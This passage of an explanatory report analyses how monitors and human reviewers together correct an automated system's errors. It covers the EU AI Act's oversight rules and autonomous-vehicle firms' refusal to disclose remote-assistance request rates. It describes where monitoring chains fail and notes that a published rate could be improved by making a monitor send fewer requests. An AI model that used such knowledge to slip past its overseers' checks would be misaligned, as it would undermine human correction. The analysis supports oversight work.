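Suppose that a monitor catches 90 per cent of a system's errors, an answer arrives in time in 95 per cent of those cases, and the person then decides correctly in 80 per cent. Of 1,000 errors:

| Step | Success rate | Errors still on course for correction | Errors lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches the error | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The answer arrives in time | 95% | 855 | 45 |
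| The person decides correctly | 80% | 684 | 171 |

The arrangement corrects 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68 per cent, of the errors. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its monitor catches 90 per cent of errors, even though nearly a third of all errors would go uncorrected.

To decide what to improve first, the team can calculate the effect of halving each step's failure rate:

| Improvement | Errors corrected |
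|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| The monitor misses 5% instead of 10% | 72.2% |
| 2.5% of answers are late instead of 5% | 70.2% |
| 10% of decisions are wrong instead of 20% | 77.0% |

If the three improvements cost about the same, the team should improve the person's decisions first. Even a perfect monitor would raise the total to only 76 per cent, because the person would answer some of the extra requests late or wrongly. The team might therefore gain more by making requests clearer or sending fewer needless ones than by improving the monitor.

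The order can change when some errors do more harm than others. If the fallback is safe, the 45 late answers may cause only a delay. If the 100 errors that the monitor misses include most of the dangerous ones, the monitor should come first.

The multiplication works only with *conditional* rates, meaning that the team measures each step on the cases that passed the previous ones:

P(corrected) = P(caught) × P(in time, if caught) × P(right, if caught and in time)

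A team can easily use the wrong rate for the last step. Suppose the monitor also sends 9,000 needless requests, and the person answers 95 per cent of them in time and correctly allows 99 per cent of those. The person is then right in 97 per cent of all answers. Using that figure instead of 80 per cent would give a total of 83 per cent, which is far too high.

Steps can also fail on the same cases. Anthropic's testers, for example, were least likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed. A similar problem arises when a team extends the person's deadline, because the additional answers may concern the hardest cases, where the person may be right less than 80 per cent of the time.

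Testing the whole chain shows whether the separate rates, when combined, correctly predict the overall result. If the team plants 200 errors, it should expect the arrangement to correct about 137, though chance will usually cause the number to vary between 124 and 150. If it corrects only 110, at least one rate is probably wrong for the conditions of the full test.

### What European law will require

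People outside the company usually can't run these tests, so they have to rely on what the law makes the company do or reveal. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

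These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products.

Many software agents may never have to comply with Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall within Article 14, but a coding agent that tidies a developer's files probably would not.

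Where the article does apply, an inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and that the instructions mention automation bias, but it is much harder to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on AI providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An operator can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, so results from planted cases would be better evidence than a training certificate.

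### The dispute over request rates

In February 2026, Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles request help, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give the rate, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. Their letters give these reasons:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The rate is a trade secret that would help competitors. The raw number is "not material", because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. |
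| May Mobility | The rate changes constantly, and companies have no standard way to measure it, so the figures could mislead. It is also confidential. |
| Nuro | Publishing the details that Markey requested could weaken security, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information. |
| Tesla | The letter skips the question. It says that answers to some of Markey's questions would reveal trade secrets. |
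| Aurora | The frequency varies. The company offered to discuss confidential details in a private briefing. |
| Motional and Zoox | Their letters give neither a rate nor a reason for withholding it. |

Markey's office argues that companies that make bold claims about their vehicles' safety should tell the public how much those vehicles depend on people. It considers Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's remote staff can sometimes drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla describes this as a last resort.

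The companies are right that a single rate could mislead, but that is a reason to define the rate properly and publish other measures beside it. One company's cars might send staff requests to check whether a seat is clean, while another's might send requests only about blocked roads. A company that had to publish only its total could also improve the figure by setting its monitor to send fewer requests, which could make the cars more dangerous. Companies could report requests per 1,000 miles by type, the share of requests that the car resolves before anyone answers, the 99th percentile of response times, and the number of harmful or illegal manoeuvres that follow an answer.

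The trade-secret argument is harder to assess from outside. A request rate might help a rival judge Waymo's progress, but it would not tell the rival how to build a better car. Regulators could receive the detailed figures in confidence and publish a summary. This would protect most commercial details, but the public would have to trust the regulators' reading of the figures.

Independent audits are another option. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one of its centres. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guidelines. Such an audit can establish that staff receive the right training, but Waymo's description of this one doesn't include figures for how often they answer correctly. The wrong answer in Austin came in January 2026, after the audit. One error doesn't discredit the audit, but it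 illustrates why outsiders would want those figures as well as a review of procedures.

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements and had urged NHTSA to investigate. In July, NHTSA opened a public consultation on new guidance that will cover remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

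California's new law will provide some of the missing evidence. Companies will have to give the state quarterly records of crashes, immobilised vehicles, obstructions and the response times of the technicians they send out, and the state will publish summary statistics for each company. Legal 500 does not list the rate of requests for human help among these records, so outsiders will be able to count immobilised vehicles but not the cases where a person's answer kept a vehicle moving.
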